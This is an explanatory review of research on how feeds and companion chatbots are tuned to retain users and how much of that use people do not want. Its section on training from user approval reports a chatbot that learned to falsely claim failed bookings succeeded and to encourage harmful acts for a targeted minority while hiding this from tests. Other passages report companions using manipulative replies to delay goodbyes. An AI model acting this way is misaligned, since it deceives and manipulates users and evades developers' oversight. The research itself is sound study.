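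In other respects a company is better placed than the researchers were. It may have years of records about each user, and it can test its software on millions of people rather than simulating them. So 70 percent is not necessarily an upper limit, or a good estimate of what a feed achieves. The experiments show that this kind of steering is possible when the choices are simple and the software controls the rewards.

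### More use and less value

Software that learns what keeps people using an app can serve them badly if using it more doesn't mean they like it more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can happen even when a company only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. He may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would take it away.

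In their model, a user has two selves. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app and would like to leave after seeing enough. The impulsive self responds to whatever is on the screen, and if a post appeals to it, she moves on to the next one before the thoughtful self can step in. The average number of items she sees in a visit, T, and the net value of the visit to her, S, are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

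S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the value of an item to a user who is still interested, and W is what she would get from spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, q is the probability that she still wants more, and p, which the paper calls moreishness, is the probability that the item draws her on whether or not she does. The first part of each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she sees after she has had enough, when she gets nothing from each item and forgoes W.

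Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The company then makes its content increasingly moreish without improving it.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

To the company, the first three rows look like steady progress. Then she abruptly quits, because a visit at p = 0.9 would leave her worse off. In this example, her visits are longest just before she quits, when the app is worth no more to her than staying away.

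The company could also have lengthened her visits by improving its content. If q rises to 0.93 and p stays at 0, she again sees about 14 items, but the visit is now worth about 7 to her. Someone who looks only at visit length cannot tell this visit from the one worth 1. Moreish content can also leave her better off if it is somewhat better and she sees only a little more of it. It harms her only when the extra items she did not want outweigh the improvement.

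The model assumes that the thoughtful self's judgment is the one that counts, but a person might reasonably object that she enjoyed the extra four videos and that her later regret is just guilt. The model also assumes that the thoughtful self decides whether to open the app at all, which protects her from any app that would make her worse off overall. If she opens it out of habit whenever she sits down at nine o'clock, she loses some of this protection, and the company may never see the sudden departure that would have warned it.

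Milli and colleagues measured the gap between what people use and what they prefer on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

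People wanted the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But for political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also a little happier. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform.

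People slightly preferred the algorithm's feed overall. But while the algorithm lengthened visits, it hardly improved people's opinion of what they saw, and worsened it for political tweets. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them.

Ranking by what people say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards her opponents. Users' ratings can mislead a learning system in other ways, and companies that train chatbots on user feedback face a related problem.

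### Changing what people want

Recommenders learn a user's tastes, but what they show her can also change those tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that some recommenders have an incentive to cause such changes.

A recommender trained to maximise immediate engagement picks whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. One trained to maximise engagement over months can also increase it by changing the user's tastes. Suppose a man likes chess and football equally, but the platform has a hundred football videos for every one about chess. If he came to prefer football, it would be much easier to keep him supplied with videos he likes. The system trained on long-term engagement might therefore show him more football than he currently wants, because of how that would shift his tastes over the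 following months. It would need no explicit instruction to change him, since training would favour whichever choices led to more engagement.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. The far-sighted system drove nearly all of them towards the same narrow set of preferences, and the short-sighted one did the same, but less strongly. The researchers compared these shifts with how preferences drifted under random recommendations, which they took to approximate how people would change with no recommender. A system penalised for moving users far from safe baselines like this one still kept them engaged.

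The simulation shows that the incentive can work as predicted, but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the rules by which the users' tastes changed. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

A recommender's effect on people's tastes is difficult to measure because discovering a taste and creating one look alike in the records. In the Google experiment, users who saw more unfamiliar topics went on to engage with more and more of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as finding interests that the system had not known about. A woman who watches her first video on beekeeping and then twenty more may already have been interested in the subject, or the videos may have created the interest. She may be pleased either way. Carroll and colleagues worry about drift towards tastes that are convenient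 for the platform and that she might reject if she could see the whole process.

Evidence on political attitudes gives some reason for caution. Milli and colleagues found that people felt slightly worse about their political opponents right after reading tweets the algorithm had chosen. But they also cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, where changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though researchers had earlier suspected its recommendations of leading people there. However, feelings about a rival party may be unusually hard to change, and a user's taste in videos could be easier to shift.

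### What the designers intended

Companies and their researchers are often open about wanting people to come back. Chen and colleagues describe it as desirable for casual users to move into the most active group, and Duolingo built its algorithm to bring more people back to their lessons. The designers may sincerely regard increased use as a sign that people are happier.

An intention to act against users' wishes is harder to find, and neither Kleinberg and colleagues' model nor Carroll and colleagues' simulation requires one. A well-meaning company can make its users worse off by mistaking long visits for satisfaction, and software can learn to change people's tastes without being told to. The harm is then easier to excuse and easier to overlook, because anyone looking for bad motives would find none.

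A company's excuse that it didn't intend an effect gets weaker as it learns more about that effect. Suppose a product team finds in its own surveys that people regret the last twenty minutes of their evening visits. If the company keeps rewarding the software for those minutes, it has accepted the regret, even though it never set out to cause it.

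## Chatbots and companions built or trained to retain users

A recommender can only choose among posts that someone has already made, so the owner of a feed mostly tunes the selection. The company behind a chatbot can tune the content itself, because the chatbot writes each reply for one person. It does this using a large language model, which is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chatbot can mention a sister's wedding that the user brought up last week, and it answers within seconds at any hour. Some chatbots also send the first message.

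Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, but only 4 percent did so daily.

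### Which mechanisms carry over

A message from a companion is a prompt, like any other notification, but it seems to come from someone who expects an answer. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) analyses the logs of a system that could write to people unprompted. The system held back more than 99 percent of the messages it drafted, often because they repeated the theme of its recent messages. People answered 22 percent of the unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 73 percent of the replies they got during a conversation. This gap is unsurprising, since someone who has just written is already holding the phone. The 22 percent also doesn't show that the messages brought anyone back, because some of these people would have written within the hour anyway. Withholding messages at random, as the HeartSteps trial did with its suggestions to walk, would show whether the messages bring people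 back.

Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time, and some apps have a button that replaces a disappointing reply with a new one. Pressing it is a little like playing a slot machine, because the quality of the next reply is unpredictable. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites design research that lists unpredictable replies among the features that might encourage addictive use. This is still a proposal, because the main chatbot trials did not compare predictable replies with unpredictable ones of the same average quality.

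The evidence is better for social reward. On a social network, approval has to come from other people, who may be offline or may not give it, while a chatbot can supply it on demand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test in which a company trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions from its users. The version trained hardest for this earned 28 percent more. Its most visible change was a bubblier tone, and the reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users evidently reward warmth, but the figures don't measure time spent or return visits.

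*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The romance may be a sign of a long conversation rather than its cause, since a user who is already absorbed is also more likely to turn romantic.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to talk to a companion chatbot every day with people assigned to play word games every day. Of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey, 14 had kept using the chatbot after the daily task ended, and six were still using it at the time of the survey. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 had kept playing, and 26 were still playing. Daily repetition therefore did not make the chatbot unusually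 habit-forming. However, the researchers had told these participants to use a companion, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

### Training for longer conversations

The clearest early account of a company training a chatbot to retain users is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from Chai Research. The researchers first trained a language model further on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model to score replies, using records of users' conversations. A reply counted as a success if the user kept writing after it or didn't ask for a replacement. When someone sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app delivered the highest-scoring one.

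The researchers tried three versions of the scoring model on new users for thirty days and compared each with a chatbot that had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +24% | +12% |
| The user does not ask for a replacement | +4% | +25% |
| Both | +17% | +30% |

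These are relative changes, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would normally have come back on day 30, about 130 would have with the best version.

In the first two rows, choosing replies that kept people writing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in return visits. Avoiding replies that people disliked hardly lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much. A company that wants people to return may therefore do better by annoying them less than by prolonging each conversation. Ease also affected how long people stayed. When Irvine and colleagues deliberately slowed the replies, one extra second shortened conversations by 3 percent and two seconds by 6 percent.

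They assumed that people who stay are enjoying themselves, the same inference that Kleinberg and colleagues' party host makes about the potato chips. A follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), noted that retention might not match what developers really care about, and went further by also measuring the average time each visitor spent.

Chai's models were tiny by today's standards, and later work optimises for more than one thing. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Their scoring model predicts 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as gaining an insight, complaining, or coming back within a few days. Each reply's score is a weighted sum of these predictions, as in a feed's ranking system.

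Before trying this on real people, they tested different weights on a simulated user. Choosing replies only for predicted return visits worked poorly, because a single reply seldom visibly affects whether someone comes back days later. Choosing replies only to make the user agree produced 95 percent of the improvement in predicted retention that came from using all 26 signals. But the simulated users then wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Someone reading the figures might have thought they felt better, when they were only disclosing less. Choosing replies that drew long messages instead led users to ruminate. One training method produced a chatbot that scored well on predicted retention while repeating the same filler.

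Zhu and colleagues say that the full set of signals avoided these failures, and that it brought more people back in a live test. They defend retention as a goal by arguing that nobody can benefit from a support chatbot they have stopped using, and that people who use Ash more tend to improve more. The first point is fair, but the second is a correlation, and people who are getting better may be more inclined to continue.

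### Training on users' approval

A company could instead train its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that already had safety training, let it talk to simulated users, trained it on those users' ratings, and repeated the cycle.

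In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users in therapy-like conversations wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it.

Real users would not all reward such replies, so the researchers divided the simulated ones into a majority who rated bad advice poorly and a minority who rated it well. Even when the minority was 2 percent, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about their character, and gave them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also often failed to detect the change.

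Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it began to talk users out of travelling.

No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward harmful responses, so the study doesn't show how many people would give a thumbs-up to dangerous advice. It does show that a model can find a small group of susceptible users without being told to look for them. It goes further than Dezfouli and colleagues' games, in which software learned to steer people by arranging rewards, because here the software wrote the persuasive text itself.

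### Answering a goodbye

People often say goodbye before they leave a conversation with a chatbot, so the app can detect that they are about to go, which a feed can only predict. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of records, and in more than half of very long conversations.

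Researchers had a language model play the user of a companion app, exchange four messages with the companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times in each of six popular apps. In five of them, the researchers classed 37 percent of the replies as attempts to delay the exit. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too early or hurting the companion, some tempted the user with a reason to stay, and some described physically holding the user back. The rates ranged from 59 percent for PolyBuzz and 57 percent for Talkie down to 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

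De Freitas and colleagues regard these replies as a tactic that serves the companies' business interests, and the contrast with Flourish fits that view. But the audit could not show who or what produced the replies. Several of the apps let people talk to many different characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may write a jealous goodbye without any instruction to retain users. Chai had openly trained its chatbot to retain users, yet it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five.

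The experiments are more informative about the effect. In one, 1,161 American adults talked to an AI companion for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea not to abandon the companion | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
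| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

According to the paper's summary, engagement rose by up to 14 times. The baseline was very small, though, and the best reply added about 80 seconds. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have come back the next day.

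The hint creates Loewenstein's information gap just as the user has decided to leave, but curiosity explained only a small part of its effect. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, those who got the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who got a plain farewell. The researchers' analysis attributed only six or seven seconds of extra time to this curiosity. Neither guilt nor enjoyment, which was about 57 in both groups, explained why people stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

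Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, but not extra time, because people wrote back to protest and then left. Many replied just to be polite. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent did so courteously or softened their exit, including one who offered to come back after eight o'clock. People rated their curiosity and anger only after the conversation, so they may partly have been explaining to themselves why they had stayed.

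In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that they used the app. The plea and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the hint did neither. A company that watched for complaints would therefore drop the clingy replies and keep the hint, which worked best.

### Loneliness, wanting and liking

Longer trials have measured the effects of regular use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

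People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for how they were at the start. The researchers did not assign how much time people spent with it, so heavy use may not have caused these differences. Someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the average person would have been better off without one.

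People randomly assigned to the expressive voice used the chatbot most, for about six minutes a day compared with just over four for those assigned to text. Once the analysis adjusted for time, they were slightly less dependent on it than text users, though the voices' advantage over text faded among heavy users. The adjustment makes this comparison harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that whatever makes a chatbot more engaging must also make people more dependent.

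Kirk and colleagues distinguished how much people liked a chatbot from how much they wanted it, as incentive sensitisation theory does for drugs. In their main trial, 2,028 participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the same model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in its internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship, which the cold, formal versions avoided.

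At first, people found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Over the same period, people became sadder at the thought of their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version also reported a stronger intention, by about 6 points, to seek AI companionship in future. They felt better straight after a conversation, but four weeks of conversations made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

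The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, which is the worrying pattern. Some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings drift a little, so the comparison between versions of the chatbot matters more. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Comparing warm versions that discussed personal troubles with cold ones that discussed politics, it was one more for every 11 people.

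"Wanting" here means sadness at parting, which rose mostly in the final week, before people lost the chatbot. That is closer to missing someone than to craving. Participants also had to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so there was no way to tell whether they would have sought it out themselves. Most people in the trial with word games stopped, although they were free to continue.

People liked a moderately warm model best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, which is when warmth seems most attractive. A company could make its chatbot too warm this way without ever measuring retention.

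Evidence on loneliness is mixed. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one study in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and another in which daily texting with a real student helped more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being, through less contact with people. Companions could relieve loneliness in the short term and still displace human contact in the long term.

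The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The difference was still there two weeks after the ban ended. The effect is small, participants knew which group they were in, and more people dropped out of the one-day group.

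Eighty-four percent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. During a two-week break from it, some asked a relative for a recipe or talked an idea over with a colleague. A tool can replace such contact even if nobody designed it to be charming or hard to leave. The break did not clearly change people's use afterwards. Those who had taken it said they used ChatGPT less than the others did, but the records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

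### People who say they are addicted

Trials of ordinary adults can miss rare cases, so other researchers have studied people's accounts of their own use on the forum Reddit. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments about addictive use and distinguished three types. Some people could not stop role-playing in invented stories, some were attached to a companion, and some kept asking one question after another, which the paper calls an "epistemic rabbit hole". Many reported conflicts with the rest of their lives and relapses after quitting.

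Shen and colleagues trace all three to the "AI Genie", the idea that users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. This explanation fits poorly with the comparison to slot machines. If people stay because the chatbot reliably gives them the story or sympathy they asked for, unpredictable rewards are not the main attraction. Ease and reliability may be enough to keep them, as they seem to be for the gamblers who played to reach "the zone".

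*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. The researchers extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with companions, sorted them by the role the companion played, and looked for signs of addiction in the text. Posts about romantic partners most often described using the chatbot to change one's mood. Disruption to daily life came up more with coaches (25 percent of cases) and guardians (19 percent). This doesn't show that coaches are more dangerous than romantic partners, because people who want a coach often have something going wrong already and are likely to write about it.

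Neither study can show how common addiction is. Shen and colleagues found their posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and Agarwal and colleagues took only popular posts from the largest companion community. People who are happy with their chatbot use have less reason to post about it, and nobody in either sample had a diagnosis. Critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful category, since there is little evidence that it stops people from functioning. The posts are still good evidence that some people want to stop and find it hard.

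The longitudinal study *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found that strong motivation to use AI and emotional use of it were better warning signs of problematic use than personal characteristics. It found no strong evidence of a vulnerable type of person. Even people whom researchers had earlier instructed to use AI for emotional purposes were not especially at risk.

### What the companies say they want

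OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about how long people spent using ChatGPT than about whether they left having done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which offer users a point at which to stop but can be dismissed. OpenAI has warned that chatbots could be addictive, and its staff helped to run the trial that linked heavy use with dependence. Some providers now let users choose a more businesslike tone, which would suit people who tire of a chatbot that tries to be their friend, as many of Kirk and colleagues' participants did.

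Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and, in some cases, advertisements, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that all three bring in more when people stay longer. A user who tried to delete her Character.AI account in 2025 saw a message saying she would lose "the love that we shared". But every reply costs money to generate, so a subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks all day may be worth less to the company than one who opens the app twice a week. This gives the company a reason to care more about return visits than hours of use.

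Return visits still guide development. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta forecasts the effect of a change to its assistant before any user tries it. A scoring model uses the assistant's replies to 4,832 stored conversations to estimate how likely each user would be to start another session within six hours. Meta's researchers checked the forecasts against 113 comparisons from later live experiments. When an experiment found a clear rise or fall in engagement, the forecast never predicted the opposite. Meta has used the forecasts to choose between versions of the assistant's underlying model and between sets of standing instructions for the assistant.

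Meta tests these forecasts against engagement, so they can be accurate without showing whether users were better off. A person may come back within six hours because the first answer was excellent or because it left something out.

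## How much of this use people do not want

A company's records don't show whether people want to use its product as much as they do. Researchers can find out more by giving people a way to use it less and seeing whether they take it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, did this with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not hint at the subject of the study. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

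### Paying people to use less

A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks, up to $150. They used the six apps 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, less than the others. Much of their use was evidently worth less to them than $2.50 an hour. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

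Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Anyone who expected lower use to become easier with practice had a reason to cut down early, because that would help them earn more later. Participants predicted quite accurately that the effect of the payments would last, yet they cut down during those three weeks only about 12 percent as much as someone who fully accounted for this would have.

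Separately, the researchers gave 60 percent of the participants a feature for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When their time ran out, most participants could get more that day, either at once or after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes, depending on their version of the feature. Using the feature was optional and earned participants nothing, but 78 percent still had limits strict enough to affect them in the last three weeks of the study. The feature reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

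On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the use-limiting feature for another three weeks. Someone who trusted themselves to stop when they meant to would have no reason to pay for it.

Before the experiment, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the rest said they used them too much, and on average they wanted to use them 34 percent less.

### Separating habit from temptation

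Allcott and colleagues define digital addiction as a combination of habit and poor self-control. They use "habit" to mean only that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, which is broader than a link between a cue and an action. A woman who spends three weeks away from Facebook may use it less afterwards because she has lost touch with people there, or because she found she prefers reading novels. The lasting effect of the payments therefore shows that past use affects later use, but not that people open these apps automatically.

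Poor self-control means using something more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. It differs from habit, and either can occur without the other. A pianist who practises more each month out of habit may have no wish to stop. A man who finishes a box of chocolates every Christmas may regret it each time but not think about chocolate for the rest of the year.

The experiment uses the payments to measure habit and the limits to measure self-control. A limit lets people hold themselves to an earlier decision, so the researchers' model treats the resulting fall in use as the effect of temptation. Use fell by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. Since a payment of $2.50 an hour had reduced use by 56 minutes a day, the model values temptation at 24/56 of that payment, or about $1.09 an hour. A charge of that size would reduce use to what people would have chosen in advance.

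Habit is estimated from how quickly the effect of the payments faded. In the model, an extra minute of use a day in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. If the extra minute continues indefinitely, these later effects add up to about half a minute a day. Permanently removing temptation would therefore cut daily use by 24 minutes directly, another 12 through weaker habit, 6 more because of those 12, and so on, for a total of about 48 minutes, or 31 percent of all use.

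This 31 percent is the study's best-known result, but only about half of it comes directly from what people did when they had limits. The rest depends on the model, which predicts that the effect of the limits would grow as old habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly over the twelve weeks. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habit responds differently to limits and payments. On the other hand, many participants could override their limits, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave estimates above 31 percent.

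The participants also joined the study through an advertisement during a pandemic, before short videos spread across the major platforms, so the figure could be quite different today.

The estimate also does not measure how much of the temptation comes from design. The experiment did not change any feature of the apps, and it included web browsers, which people use for many purposes. The same participants said they exercised too little and ate too much unhealthy food, though no software was learning how to keep them from exercising. People would probably spend some unwanted time even on a feed that was not designed to hold their attention.

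People can overuse something and still be glad to have it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. In the experiment, people who were paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

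According to the model, temptation adds an average of 48 minutes a day, but less than 10 minutes for about a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

### Who is addicted

Someone who means to put her phone down at half past nine but keeps using it until ten has a self-control problem. She isn't necessarily addicted in the clinical sense, which usually involves symptoms such as craving, withdrawal and continued use despite harm.

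Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who had earlier studied habitual posting, compared how many people think they are addicted to Instagram with how many have symptoms of addiction. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) describes their survey of 380 American Instagram users. Eighteen percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5 percent agreed substantially. Only 2 percent, or about eight people, had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

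Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage contributes to this gap. In three years of American news, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". These counts show which term journalists prefer, but not whether readers got their beliefs about themselves from the news.

Anderson and Wood tested how the word "addiction" affects people in an experiment with another 824 Instagram users. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports that one group first reflected on their addiction to Instagram, while the other went straight to questions about control and blame. The first group felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more. People who feel they have no control may not try to cut down, but the reported results don't show how much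 participants used Instagram afterwards.

The finding that 2 percent of users have symptoms of addiction is compatible with the estimate that 31 percent of use comes from poor self-control, because many people could each lose half an hour a day without being ill. Allcott and colleagues also found that 41 percent of survey participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers associated with severe addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones. That result is harder to reconcile with the 2 percent figure, although a single experience is a much weaker criterion than a cluster of symptoms, and the survey covered all phone use, not just Instagram.

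Clinicians have no agreed way to choose between such measures, because the main diagnostic manuals do not include social media addiction. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says she and her colleagues nevertheless see very serious cases, including children failing at school. Anderson and Wood's survey could not have included such children, because its participants were adults, with an average age of 44.

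Young people may also judge themselves more accurately than those adults did. *Abusive Practices, Self-regulation Strategies, and the Language of Addiction* reports interviews with young Spaniards in which only those the researchers had placed in the medium- and high-risk groups called themselves addicted. One said she kept falling back into heavy use despite trying to control it.

### Staying because others stay

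People can also be stuck on a platform without any failure of self-control. A student might dislike Instagram but use it because her friends arrange parties there. She might open it only as often as she plans to and find nothing surprising in the feed. She would be happier if Instagram vanished for everyone, but if she alone deleted it, she would miss the parties.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this situation among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much money they would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and how much they would want, or would pay, for all participating students at their college to do so together. The researchers told students that their answers could determine what actually happened, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

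| Average value to current users of four weeks' deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked the others to leave too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone leave the platform. A researcher who asked them only about leaving by themselves would conclude that the platforms make them much better off. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more than those who did.

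These answers don't seem to reflect a general dislike of technology, because students still placed a high value on navigation apps when asked about everyone losing them. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports why people kept using a platform they wanted their whole network to leave. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 percent of these users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction, so the trap does not explain all of this use, especially on TikTok.

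The amounts of money are less certain than the pattern. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen on a break. When asked directly, only 33 percent of the students who used TikTok said they would rather live in a world without it, though 60 percent would have paid for a month without it on campus. A month off with friends may appeal to people who would not want to lose TikTok for good.

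Allcott and colleagues' experiment would largely miss unwanted use by the student who stays on Instagram for the parties. She might set no limit on the app, because using it less by herself would leave her worse off, and the model would then count all her time there as wanted. The 31 percent therefore leaves out use that people would give up only if others did too. The two problems can also make each other worse. If one person scrolls for longer than she meant to and comments on her friends' posts, her friends have more reason to come back.

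### Flaws in almost any mind

Some writers on AI safety forums make a much stronger claim, that an operator with enough records of behaviour can find exploitable flaws in almost any mind. They compare these to the flaws hackers look for in software before its makers know about them. The brain evolved piecemeal, so it probably has many such flaws, but they used to be hard to find. An academic psychologist might test one idea on a few hundred volunteers, whereas a large platform observes millions of people in the same feed and can record how quickly each one scrolls past each post.

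The platform also doesn't need a theory of why anything works. A bandit algorithm can try many combinations of posts and keep those that push people toward the behavior the platform wants. By comparing a user with others who have behaved like her, it can choose the techniques most likely to work on her. It can fail many times without much loss, because each attempt takes almost no resources and she will be back the next day.

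One supposed weakness is that people avoid ideas they associate with low-status people. To discourage an idea, an operator could show it mainly in posts by cranks, and most people would never realize why they had lost interest in it. Supporters add that only the largest companies and intelligence agencies have enough data to find such weaknesses, and that they would keep them secret. Supporters therefore argue that anyone who believes people are safe has to prove it.

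Parts of this argument are sound. Dezfouli and colleagues' software did learn to exploit patterns in human choices without anyone telling it how. It is much less clear that an operator who can influence small choices in a game could also influence what almost anyone thinks.

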